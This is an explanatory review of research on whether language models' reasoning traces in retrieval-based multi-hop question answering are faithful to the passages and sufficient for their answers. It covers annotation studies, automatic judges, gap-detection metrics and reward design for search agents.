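| Groundedness violation | No passage supports it, because the model invented, remembered or guessed it | The passages do not give the place where the director Mario Bava died. The step infers Rome, because the film is Italian and the only Polish embassy mentioned is in Rome. |
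| Contradiction | It conflicts with an explicit statement in a passage | According to the passage, the French won the Battle of Borodino. According to the step, the Russians won. |
| Confusion | It takes information from the passages but attaches it to the wrong person or thing, or reverses a relationship | The passage gives *hogeschool* as a Dutch and Belgian term and *ammattikorkeakoulu* as the Finnish one. The step uses *hogeschool* for Finland too. |
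| Evidence neglect | It treats information as missing when a passage contains it, or loses track of a change | The passage gives the era in which the Circus Maximus was built. According to the step, the passages do not mention this. |

Trace B's first step, "Paolo Conti directed *The Salt Road*", is a case of confusion because it credits the film's producer with directing, while P1 credits Marta Rinaldi. This is close to a contradiction, but P1 does not explicitly rule out that Conti also directed the film. "Marta Rinaldi did not direct *The Salt Road*" would be a plain contradiction. Overlaps like this between error types probably help explain why the annotators agreed less on the type of error than on whether there was one.

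Trace C would get no bad labels at all, because labels attached to individual steps cannot record a missing one.

### Right answers after bad steps

In the test set, the annotators marked 44.0% of the steps on MuSiQue and 49.0% of those on 2WikiMultihopQA as unfaithful. The rates for the exam questions were about 30%. Pham and colleagues suggest that multi-hop questions give a model more chances to go wrong, because it has to find and connect facts across passages. The Wikipedia questions also come with more text, a median of 1,562 words compared with 128 for the exam questions. Across models, the share of unfaithful steps ranged from 16.1% for Gemma 4 31B to 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Groundedness violations made up 46.2% of the evidence errors.

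The main result is that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. On the Wikipedia questions, the figure was 51.6%. The share of correct answers that rest on unfaithful steps is a different quantity. Two invented systems, each with 1,000 traces, show how much the two can differ.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with a bad step | 100 | 700 |
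| Correct answers among them | 50 | 350 |
| Traces without a bad step | 900 | 300 |
| Correct answers among them | 800 | 270 |
| Share of bad-step traces with a correct answer | 50% | 50% |
| Share of correct answers with a bad step | 6% | 56% |

Both systems would match the GRACE result, but correct answers from system 1 will seldom have a bad step behind them, while those from system 2 usually will, because bad steps are more common in system 2 overall.

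The GRACE test set cannot show how common unfaithful steps are in ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which the judges disagreed. Judges seldom disagree about a trace that plainly copies the right facts from the passages, so the test set contains few of these. The rates of 44% and 49% are therefore probably too high for ordinary traces from the same models. Another part of the study allows a rough comparison. Before a reinforcement learning experiment, automatic judges rated about 22% of Qwen3-8B's steps unfaithful, while in the test set the five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, averaged 43.7%. The two figures come from different graders and different questions, but selecting for disagreement would produce a gap in this direction.

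The selection also affects the 49.5% figure, but the direction is harder to determine. The judges may have disagreed most about subtle errors, which could be less likely than obvious ones to lead to a wrong answer.

### Do the bad steps matter?

If half of the traces with a bad step end in the right answer, many of the bad steps may be harmless. Two studies that used other kinds of questions support this.

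In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to split traces into small steps and link each step to the earlier ones it builds on. A language model also marked the faulty steps in traces for competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In the traces of three reasoning models, which write at length before answering, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no link to the final answer, 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Many of the unlinked steps belonged to approaches that the model tried and abandoned.

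Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to difficult physics questions. Of these, 107 contained an error, and 24 of the 107 still had the right answer. In total, 154 solutions had the right answer, so 16% of the correct answers came with an error in the reasoning, a percentage that the GRACE result doesn't provide.

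Yeadon and colleagues then sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution. Eight were in exploratory reasoning or were later corrected by the model. Seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra too small to change the answer. Only two were substantive failures in the argument for the answer. One of these was on a question about whether a particular frequency rises or falls when a violinist fits a mute. The model's argument was that an amplitude falls, but its answer, "down", was correct because the frequency falls too. Trace B similarly takes the right value from the wrong item.

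Two out of 24 is a small share, but the count has limits. The annotators recorded only the first false step in each solution, so the classification could have missed a more serious error later. The lead author also had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24.

A third study, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. The researchers trained small models on artificial arithmetic word problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. On problems with exactly 15, only 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. This rose to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23, even though the models had seen only valid traces in training. At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces had no fault in their form or arithmetic. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly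 always because a step used the wrong quantity.

None of these three studies involves questions about documents. Puduppully and colleagues used models about the size of GPT-2, a system from 2019, and warn against extrapolating to leading models, so the 31.6% is not an estimate for any system in use. But their result shows that when a model reaches a correct answer, the errors in its reasoning are not always confined to abandoned steps or side remarks, and that such errors can become much more common when problems are harder than those in training.

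The finding about abandoned approaches applies poorly to GRACE. The traces that Lee and colleagues analysed can have hundreds of steps (one model averaged 456 on the mathematics problems), whereas the median GRACE trace on a Wikipedia question has four, which leaves little room for abandoned approaches. The links also describe only the written argument. When Lee and colleagues measured how much hiding one step changed the model's probabilities for a later one, the results matched the links poorly, so a step that is unused in the written argument may still have influenced the model.

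GRACE contains both harmless errors and errors on which the answer depends. In one exam question, a man sells a bicycle without knowing much about its condition, and under the stated principle, a sale is fraud only if the seller knows the item is defective. Qwen3-8B first treated the sale as fraud, then corrected this because the seller did not know of the defect, and answered correctly. The first step is unfaithful, but a reader will see the correction in the next step.

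In a MuSiQue question, the model had to name the main international airport of the city where a footballer's team is based. The passages link the player to the club IF Brommapojkarna but do not state where it is. Qwen3.5-27B added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The annotators marked this step as a groundedness violation. The added fact is true, but the answer depends on it and the documents do not state it. This matters little to someone looking up an airport, but it should matter to a hospital that wants every answer to come from its own guidelines, because the next fact the model adds from memory may be out of date.

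The label "unfaithful" therefore covers steps with very different consequences. An audit would be more informative if it also recorded whether each unfaithful step is true and whether the answer still follows without it. Trace B's first step is false, and B's answer doesn't follow without it. If trace A had the extra sentence "Rinaldi also produced the film", that sentence would be false too, but A's answer would still follow without it.

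The GRACE figures suggest that some bad steps lead to wrong answers. On the Wikipedia questions in the test set, the average F1 for answers was 60 to 62, but only 51.6% of the traces with a bad step ended in the right answer. F1 and the share of right answers are not quite the same measure, and hard questions may cause both bad steps and wrong answers. Still, if bad steps were unrelated to wrong answers, traces with a bad step should end in the right answer about as often as the rest.

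### How well automatic judges find bad steps

Pham and colleagues also tested how well a range of models could replace the human annotators. Each model received the passages, the question, the trace and the definitions of the error categories, and had to label every step. The table gives the F1 for spotting unfaithful steps, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful steps that the model flags). The last column gives the F1 for naming the type of error.

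| Judge | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | All four datasets | Type of error, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.1 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.6 | 81.9 | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.5 | 83.1 | 75.7 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 55.1 | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training on GRACE | 75.7 | 79.1 | 66.0 | 58.0 |

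Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best judge overall, but GPT-5.4 does better on both Wikipedia datasets. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the highest score on 2WikiMultihopQA, even though the selection of the test set puts it at a disadvantage against outside models. It was one of the three judges whose disagreements determined the test set, and whenever they disagreed about a step's faithfulness, at least one of them had to be wrong.

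Without extra training, Llama 3.1 8B has an F1 of 53 on MuSiQue, too low to be useful for this task. A judge that flagged every step would score 61, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.44, assuming that the score treats unfaithful steps as the class to detect. After training on the GRACE training set, Llama nearly matches the much larger models on the Wikipedia questions but remains well behind them on the exam questions.

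Judges score higher when they are given the error categories. When Pham and colleagues removed the categories and asked only whether each step was faithful, F1 across the four datasets fell from 77.5 to 68.8 for Gemma 4 31B and from 74.6 to 68.7 for Qwen3.5-27B. On the Wikipedia questions alone, Qwen's F1 fell by only 2.6 points. The categories may help a judge catch errors it would otherwise miss. They may also bring its criteria closer to those of the annotators, who worked from the same definitions. In that case, part of the improvement comes from using the annotators' definitions and would shrink under another definition of faithfulness.

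An F1 of about 80 is good enough to help a person decide which traces to read, but not to certify a single trace. Suppose a judge has a precision and recall of 0.8 and 45% of steps are bad, which is roughly the case for the best judges on the Wikipedia questions. Out of 1,000 steps, the judge finds 360 of the 450 bad ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 550 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 16%. If its errors on different steps are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one step in about half of all flawless four-step traces.

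The flags become less reliable when bad steps are rare. If only 5% of a system's steps are bad, the same judge will find 40 of the 50 bad steps in every 1,000 and raise about 155 false alarms, so about four out of five flags will be wrong. This estimate is pessimistic because ordinary steps are easier to judge than those in the test set and should cause fewer false alarms, but a test set of difficult cases can't show how many fewer.

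An operator can still estimate the overall rate of bad steps by correcting for the judge's errors. If the judge flags a share f of all steps and has recall r and false-alarm rate b, the true rate is (f − b)/(r − b). In the example, f is 0.195, r is 0.8 and b is 0.164, which gives the original 5%. The correction works only if r and b are accurate for the system being audited.

### Judges that fail on new material

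*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a judge's error rates on one dataset will carry over to another. The audit tested eight automatic scorers on whether the cited evidence supports a sentence in an answer. It covered answer sentences rather than reasoning steps, but comparing a claim with a passage is much the same in both cases. The audit reports AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above a randomly chosen unsupported one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

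One entailment model had the best result on AttributedQA, a dataset of short answers, with an AUROC of 0.90. On LFQA, which has long answers, it scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing. BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.69 on AttributedQA and 0.91 on LFQA. Answer length does not explain this, because the same entailment model did best on another set of long answers with shorter evidence. Other entailment models also did better on LFQA, so the poor result there is specific to this model.

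Choosing the scorer with the best average did not solve the problem. When Ding and colleagues picked the best scorer on three datasets and applied it to a fourth, it scored 0.17 lower on average than the best scorer for that dataset. A language model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, did not have this drop, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.92, but it cost about a hundred times as much and failed to return a usable score for 15% of the items.

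Human labels are still needed even when several language models agree, because the models can make the same mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other on whether evidence supported a sentence (a kappa of 0.83) but much less with people (about 0.47). Shared mistakes may also affect the GRACE training set, whose labels come from agreement among language models, although training on those labels did bring small models closer to the human labels in the test set.

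A verifier's accuracy also depends on the kind of step it checks. Jacovi and colleagues found that an entailment model from the TRUE project, which also supplied the checker in the key-fact test, was the best of their verifiers at judging whether a paragraph supported a factual step, with an F1 of 88. It scored only 47 at judging whether a step followed from earlier ones, the lowest of the models they tested. Larger language models also did worse at checking logic than at checking support. A judge that reliably checks "Rinaldi was born in Turin, Italy" against P2 may therefore be unreliable on "So the director was born in Italy".

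The physics study suggests that a judge meant to catch cases like trace B should not see the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in the solutions, with and without that answer. With it, the judges caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but they did no better on flawed solutions that ended in the right one (a change of −8 points, 95% confidence interval −20 to +3). The researchers also tested seven of the judges by presenting a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, and the rate at which the judges flagged these solutions fell by 66 points. The judges were relying heavily on whether the answers matched.

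The GRACE annotators saw the answer next to the question on the labelling screen. If people react as these models did, the annotators will have overlooked some bad steps in traces with correct answers, and the true figure will be higher than 49.5%. This is a guess, because Yeadon and colleagues did not test people. Labelling the traces again with the answer hidden would show whether it is right.

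The safest course for an operator is to have people label a sample of steps from the system under audit and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. This requires a lot of labeling when bad steps are rare. Estimating a recall of about 0.8 with a standard error of 6 percentage points takes about 50 known bad steps. If 5% of steps are bad, people will have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen steps to find that many.

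## Supported steps that do not add up to the answer

Trace C in the *Salt Road* example states that Paolo Conti produced the film and that Marta Rinaldi was born in Turin, Italy. Both steps match the passages, so a checker that scores each step for support gives each a 1, and the average is 1. Trace A also averages 1, so the average doesn't distinguish the two traces. C omits the step that Rinaldi directed the film, and an omitted step gets no score. Taking the lowest score or multiplying the scores has the same problem. Omitting a step can even raise the average. If three steps score 0.6, 1 and 1, the average is 0.87, and deleting the weakest step raises it to 1 even if the argument depends on that step.

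A checker can find the gap in trace C only by testing whether the answer follows from the trace's two statements, without using the passages. Checking the answer against the passages, as if it were another statement in the trace, would miss the gap because the passages support "Italy" whatever the trace contains.

### The local-global gap

In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people make this check. They call a trace *locally sound* (L = 1) if the passages and earlier steps support every substantive step. A trace is *globally sufficient* (G = 1) if it works toward what the question asks for (alignment) and its statements, if true, establish the answer the model submitted (closure). A response has a *local-global gap* when L = 1 and G = 0.

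Trace C has a gap of the type that Chu and colleagues call incomplete reasoning. Trace B is the reverse case, because its steps add up to the answer but the first one is false.

A gap can also take two other forms. In *path deviation*, the steps in the trace address a different question. An example would be "Conti produced *The Salt Road*. Conti was born in Milan, Italy", where both statements are true but are about the producer. In *answer decoupling*, the model reaches the right answer in the trace but submits a different one. For example, Qwen3-8B was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was older, but answered "Please Give".

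To be sure that any gap was due to the model, the researchers first removed questions that the supplied passages did not clearly answer. Two people screened 1,300 questions without seeing any model's response. They kept a question only if it was clear and the passages supported a single answer that matched the reference, and a third person resolved disagreements. This left 866 questions: 278 of 300 from 2WikiMultihopQA, 333 of 400 from HotpotQA, but only 255 of 600 from MuSiQue. The most common reasons for rejection were a missing link in the passages (165 questions) and an ambiguous or badly posed question (155).

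Three open models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral 3 8B, then answered each question once, giving 2,598 responses. Two annotators labelled each response in four passes. Without seeing the model's answer, they judged the steps and then the alignment. They saw that answer when they judged closure, and the reference answer only at the end, when they judged correctness. A right answer therefore could not make the steps look better to them, as it may have for the GRACE annotators.

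The annotators agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73 for the soundness of steps, 0.74 for alignment and 0.80 for closure. A seventh annotator settled disagreements.

The annotators found a gap in 145 responses, or 5.6%. The table gives the percentage of responses with a gap. The rows for single models use labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, which found 126 of the 145 gaps. The last row uses the human labels, calculated from the published differences between the two sets of labels.

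| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.9 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7 | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.5 | 10.1 | 5.5 |
| All three, human labels | 3.5 | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Ministral's low figure on MuSiQue is misleading. Only 30% of its traces there were locally sound, so few could have a gap. Someone who has confirmed every step of a trace needs to know how often locally sound traces still have a gap. On MuSiQue, this was about 25% for Qwen3-8B, 18% for Ministral and 10% for Qwen3-32B. On HotpotQA, it was 3 to 6%.

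Of the 484 wrong answers, 132 (27.3%) came with a gap, so checking each step separately can miss these failures. The other 13 of the 145 gaps came with right answers, out of more than 2,100 right answers. Cases like Trace C, with supported steps, a missing link and a correct answer, are therefore rare in this study. The models are small, and the two Qwen models ran with their longer "thinking" mode switched off, so the rates may not carry over to leading systems.

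### What automatic checkers miss

Chu and colleagues also tested versions of Ragas, VeriScore and AlignScore, three tools that automatically check evidence support. They set each tool to flag at most 5% of the traces that were both locally sound and globally sufficient. At that setting, the best detection rate was 40.8% for locally unsound traces but only 11.0% for traces with a gap. AlignScore, averaged over the steps, gave traces with a gap a slightly higher mean score (0.77) than fully sound traces (0.76).

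Checkers that did not use the passages did better. An entailment model from the TRUE project, which judged whether the trace implied the submitted answer, caught 64% of the incomplete traces and 57% of the decoupled answers. A language model that compared the trace with the question caught 67% of path deviations. Each missed more than half of all gaps, so an operator would need both and would have to accept more false alarms.

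Training a model on well-supported traces can make gaps more common. After such training, the share of Qwen3-8B's traces on MuSiQue that were locally sound rose from 43% to 81%, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 70%. The share of responses with a gap also rose, from 11% to 26%. This was partly because more traces were locally sound and so could have a gap, but global sufficiency also fell from 72% to 63%.

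Chu and colleagues' own training method, E-Closure, trains the model on pairs of examples that differ in a passage, the question or the trace, teaching it to change the affected step, trace or answer to match. It reduced the gap on MuSiQue to 18% and raised accuracy to 81%. Averaged over all models and datasets, gaps were still slightly more common after E-Closure (6.2%) than before any training (5.4%).

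### Scoring the whole chain

Yan, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Factual Accuracy*, 2026) look for missing links with a search procedure called LogicScore. A language model first splits the trace into single statements. The procedure starts from a statement that contains the reference answer, looks for another statement that shares a name with it, and continues in this way until it reaches something named in the question. For trace A, the path runs from Italy to Rinaldi to *The Salt Road*. For trace C, the path stops at Rinaldi because no other statement mentions her.

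LogicScore reports three numbers:

- *Completeness* is 1 if the search finds a path and 0 otherwise.
- *Essentiality* is the number of statements on the path divided by the number in the trace, or 0 if there is no path.
- *Determinateness* is 1 if a language model that sees only the question and the trace gives the same short answer as the original model.

Trace A would score 1 on completeness and 2/3 on essentiality, since its concluding sentence adds nothing to the path. Trace C would score 0 on both but could still score 1 on determinateness, because a model that reads it may guess "Italy", the only country the trace mentions.

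The table shows average scores on MuSiQue, out of 100, for five of the more than twenty models tested.

| Model | Completeness | Essentiality | Determinateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 63.9 | 27.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.9 | 35.3 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.2 | 39.0 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 12.4 | 66.0 |

The first four models did better on the easier datasets, with completeness of 73 to 79 on HotpotQA and 81 to 86 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

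The search for completeness starts from the reference answer, so the MuSiQue results do not show that about 40% of the best models' traces lack a link. If a model answers wrongly, its trace will often not mention the right answer, and completeness will be 0 even if the steps lead to the wrong answer without a gap. Determinateness uses the model's own answer, so a wrong answer can score 1. Much of the difference between the two columns may therefore come from wrong answers. Some may also come from defective questions, since Chu and colleagues had to reject many MuSiQue questions.

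A completeness of 1 does not by itself show that the reasoning is valid. The two true statements about Conti, the producer, form an unbroken path from Italy to *The Salt Road*, and so does trace B. Yan and colleagues caution that a shared name does not show that one statement follows from another. In a human check of 100 sampled cases, completeness matched people's judgments better than a language model's direct verdict did (91% overlap against 84% on MuSiQue). This suggests that the procedure reliably finds connected chains, but it does not show that those chains are valid arguments.

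### Missing evidence or bad reasoning

The retriever found P1, so the omission in trace C is the model's error. Without P1, no model could have identified the director from the passages, and the search would have been at fault. An operator would fix a bad search by improving the retriever, but would fix this omission by changing the prompt or the model.

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, assessed the retrieved evidence without looking at traces. Their system used GPT-4.1-mini to write a sub-question, retrieve three passages, and repeat until it could answer. MuSiQue supplies the correct sub-question for each hop, and a judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, decided whether the passages collected by that point contained the needed fact. The judge agreed with human labels in 92% of 200 sampled cases.

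Only 49.1% of the 6,404 hops were answerable from the retrieved passages. The share fell from 68.5% at the first hop to 43.7% at the second, 30.7% at the third and 18.5% at the fourth. Later hops concern people and places that the system has to find in earlier hops, so an early mistake spoils the searches that follow. The percentages also cover different sets of questions, because only 1,165 of the 2,417 questions have a third hop and only 405 have a fourth.

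Mo and colleagues attribute 30.7% of all hops to "retrieval failures", in which the system never found the supporting passage, and 27.3% to "extraction failures", in which it found the passage but the judge did not find the fact there. Under a stricter criterion for having found the passage, the second figure drops to 598 hops, or about 9%. The name "extraction failures" is misleading, because in 97.7% of these cases on MuSiQue no passage in the collection stated the fact, so a better reader could not have extracted it. Searching again and reranking the results raised accuracy by 25 points on retrieval failures, but neither this nor adding more passages helped with extraction failures.

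When no passage states a link, a model cannot write a trace that is both context-faithful and sufficient. It can omit the link, as in trace C, or supply it from memory, as Qwen3.5-27B did when it placed Bromma in Stockholm. The faithful response is to report that the passages are not enough to answer the question, but this earns no credit under exact match or F1. Systems often answer correctly anyway. On questions where a trained classifier flagged two hops as lacking the fact they needed, the system was right 45% of the time, though the classifier's labels differed from the judge's on about a fifth of hops.

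An operator should therefore check whether the passages are sufficient before blaming the trace. An automated judge may report gaps that do not exist, especially on questions with many hops. In *IterCOMP* (2026), GPT-4o received the answers to every sub-question and was asked whether they were enough to answer the main one. It correctly answered yes for 82% of two-hop questions but only 68% of four-hop questions, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87% to 47%. Mo and colleagues reduced this risk by having their judge consider one hop at a time.

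### What a trace may leave unsaid

Requiring a trace to state every premise can penalize sensible brevity. For example, the trace "Marta Rinaldi directed *The Salt Road*. She was born in Turin" is strictly incomplete as support for the answer "Italy", because it omits the premise that Turin is in Italy, but few readers would need that stated.

Missing steps have no natural count. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes a method in which a language model fills the gap between a premise and a claim with one, two or three intermediate steps, as requested. People also disagree about whether anything is missing. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five annotators per tweet identify arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, and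 the annotators often disagreed. Their guidelines counted an unstated part only if it was controversial, which would excuse the omission about Turin but also the one in trace C.

However, writers are poor judges of what is obvious. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that experts skip steps they find trivial when writing mathematical solutions. Training models on solutions with steps deliberately removed reduced their accuracy, by up to 28% when the omissions were severe.

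Studies of multi-hop questions differ on what counts as a gap in the reasoning. *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels a step a "missing bridge" when the evidence concerns the right person or thing but does not imply the step's claim. Two annotators agreed less on this label (kappa 0.43) than on whether a step had any gap (0.70), but the lower figure is very uncertain because it is based on only nine cases.

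| Study | What has to support the answer or step | What may go unsaid | Trace C | Turin trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues (closure) | The trace's own statements | Direct inferences, but no missing premise, even one found in a passage | Fails | Borderline |
| Yan and colleagues (completeness) | A chain of shared names in the trace | Anything outside the chain | Fails | Fails, because "Italy" is not in the trace |
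| Mo and colleagues | The retrieved passages | Minor inferences from the passages | Passes | Passes |
| Ji and colleagues | The retrieved passages | Any link that the passages supply | Passes | Passes |

Some of the links that LogicScore counts as missing may have been left out for brevity, since asking GPT-5.1 to reason step by step raised its completeness on MuSiQue from 52 to 60. Brevity can explain at most 25 of the 145 cases in the local-global gap, the ones with incomplete reasoning. In the other 120, the model reasoned toward the wrong target or submitted an answer that contradicted its own trace.

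If users are to check an answer, its trace can sensibly omit facts that any reader knows, such as Turin's location, but should include facts found only in the documents, such as Rinaldi's role as director. Otherwise the reader has to search the passages for the missing fact, which in Chu and colleagues' MuSiQue sample typically meant searching about 20 passages and 1,700 words.

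## Search agents: scoring and rewarding the links between thoughts, searches and answers

A *search agent* decides for itself what to look up. It alternates between reasoning, searching and reading the results, so its trace records what it looked for as well as what it concluded. These extra steps give users more to check and create more places for errors. Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and receives a score for each attempt. The score is usually an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

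### Search-R1 and its reward

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained agents from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to write its reasoning between two markers every time it gets new information. If it lacks some knowledge, it can write a query between another pair of markers. The program then pauses the model, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and inserts the top three passages into the text. This repeats until the model writes an answer or reaches the action limit.

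In a good run on the *Salt Road* question, the model's first thought is that it needs to find the film's director, and it searches for that. The search returns P1. The next thought is that Marta Rinaldi directed the film and that her birthplace is still missing. A second search returns P2. The last thought is that the director was born in Italy, and the model answers "Italy".

For a question x and a complete run y, the reward r(x, y) is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes

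E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference model. The KL term measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The algorithm makes the words in better-than-expected runs more likely and the words in worse-than-expected runs less likely. It leaves the retrieved passages out of this update because the model didn't write them. When Jin and colleagues included the passages, the 7B model's average exact-match score was 0.343, compared with 0.431 without them.

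All four *Salt Road* traces would earn a reward of 1. If trace B's reward were higher than expected, the algorithm would make "Paolo Conti directed *The Salt Road*" more likely, along with everything else in the trace. Over many questions, mistakes like this tend to lead to wrong answers, so the outcome reward discourages them indirectly. But the model earns nothing extra for writing down a link it doesn't need, as in trace C, or for reading a passage when it can already answer without it, as in trace D.

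The reward works well for accuracy. Averaged over seven datasets, the 7B agent's exact match was 0.431, compared with 0.304 for a model that received passages from a single search and 0.276 for one trained the same way without a search engine. Exact match is a crude measure, but a model can't raise its score by writing persuasively. Jin and colleagues chose not to use a neural reward model, partly because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training.

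### Three links

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined the traces of agents trained with outcome rewards. They scored three links.

The *thought-to-search* link holds if the query follows from a need for information expressed in the thought just before it. The entailment model from the TRUE project checks this with the thought as the premise and the query as the hypothesis, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks it separately.

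Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judges the *information-to-thought* link, which holds if the thought after a search is a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from the new passages. In one Search-R1 run, the question was about the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. A retrieved passage named Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of the banker Walter Sachs. The agent's next thought was that there was no information about Goldman's husband. The agent repeated the same search and answered "partner", which was Walter's position at Goldman Sachs.

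The *thought-to-answer* link holds if the last thought implies the answer. Xu and colleagues tried testing this with the entailment model, but it often rejected sound pairs when the answer was only a few words long. They instead checked whether the answer appeared word for word in the last thought.

The scorers are looser than these definitions. To score the information-to-thought link, the judge is prompted to decide only whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information". Trace B considers P1 but misreads it, so a judge could reasonably pass it. The word check would pass trace C because its last statement includes "Italy", but it would also pass the thought "It was probably not Italy". It would fail a trace that ends with Rinaldi's birth in Turin, although most readers would accept that as support for the answer "Italy". A trace can therefore score high on all three links and still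 lack context faithfulness or sufficiency.

### Similar accuracy, different thoughts

The table gives results for four agents with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly single-hop questions. Claude scored the first two links, and the word check scored the last. One of the agents comes from *ReSearch* (2025), which also trained a model to reason and search without example reasoning. "Search-R1 with format reward", from *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), is a variant that is also rewarded for using the markers correctly.

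| Dataset and agent | Exact match | Thought to search | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| HotpotQA: Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA: ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| HotpotQA: DeSA | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |
| Natural Questions: Search-R1 | 0.480 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
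| Natural Questions: Search-R1 with format reward | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| Natural Questions: ReSearch | 0.396 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
| Natural Questions: DeSA | 0.468 | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.575 |

On HotpotQA, Search-R1 answered 43% of the questions correctly, and the judge passed 56% of the thoughts that followed a search. On Natural Questions, the two Search-R1 variants had nearly the same accuracy, 0.480 and 0.488, but their information-to-thought scores were 0.685 and 0.241. With 3,610 test questions, chance could easily explain the difference in accuracy but not the difference in information-to-thought scores.

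Xu and colleagues read some of the traces to find out why. After receiving passages, the variant with the format reward often wrote its next query without discussing what it had found. It also tended to search until it reached the limit and had to answer. Its thoughts therefore rarely contained the answer, which explains the score of 0.032.

This agent scored 0.241 partly because many of its thoughts didn't mention the passages, so the share that misreported them is below three-quarters. The agent must still have used the passages, because a model with the same starting point that learned to answer without searching reached only 0.297 on Natural Questions, compared with this agent's 0.488. Not writing down how it used them is a failure for a user who wants to follow the reasoning, but it is a different failure from stating a false step, and the score combines the two.

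### Agreement of 94.7% and a kappa of 0.058

To check their scorers, Xu and colleagues measured how often the entailment model and Claude agreed about thought-to-search links. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the two scorers agreed in 94.7% of cases, but kappa was only 0.058. Kappa can be this low despite high agreement when both scorers give almost every link a positive label.

Suppose the two scorers judge the same 2,000 queries. Each rejects 58, but only 5 of those rejections overlap, and both approve 1,889. They therefore agree on 1,894 queries, or 94.7%. Each approves 97.1% of the queries, so if they approved at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.971² + 0.029², or 94.4%. The actual agreement is barely higher, so kappa is only about 0.06.

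Xu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to this imbalance. The imbalance does lower kappa, but a kappa near zero still means that the scorers rarely agree on which queries are bad. Their agreement supports the claim that most queries are fine, but gives little reason to trust either scorer when it rejects a query.

The published figures are also inconsistent. Claude approved 93.5% of these queries and the entailment model approved 95.1%. With those rates and 94.7% agreement, kappa should be about 0.51, but the reported value is 0.058. The HotpotQA figures for Search-R1 have the same problem. Either some of the numbers are wrong or they come from different samples, so the reported kappa may understate how well the scorers agree.

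### VERITAS: rewarding the links

Xu and colleagues then added link scores to the reward, in a training method called VERITAS. With their final settings, the reward is

R = R(exact match) + 0.05 · R(information to thought) + 0.02 · R(thought to answer)

A right answer with both links broken gets a reward of 1.00, compared with 0.07 for a wrong answer with both links intact. Because a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, the link scores matter most when the algorithm compares runs that are equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy fell when the weight on either link score went above 0.05.

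The reward leaves out the thought-to-search link, partly to save computation and partly because, according to Xu and colleagues, all the agents already scored high on it. DeSA was an exception, scoring 0.256 on HotpotQA.

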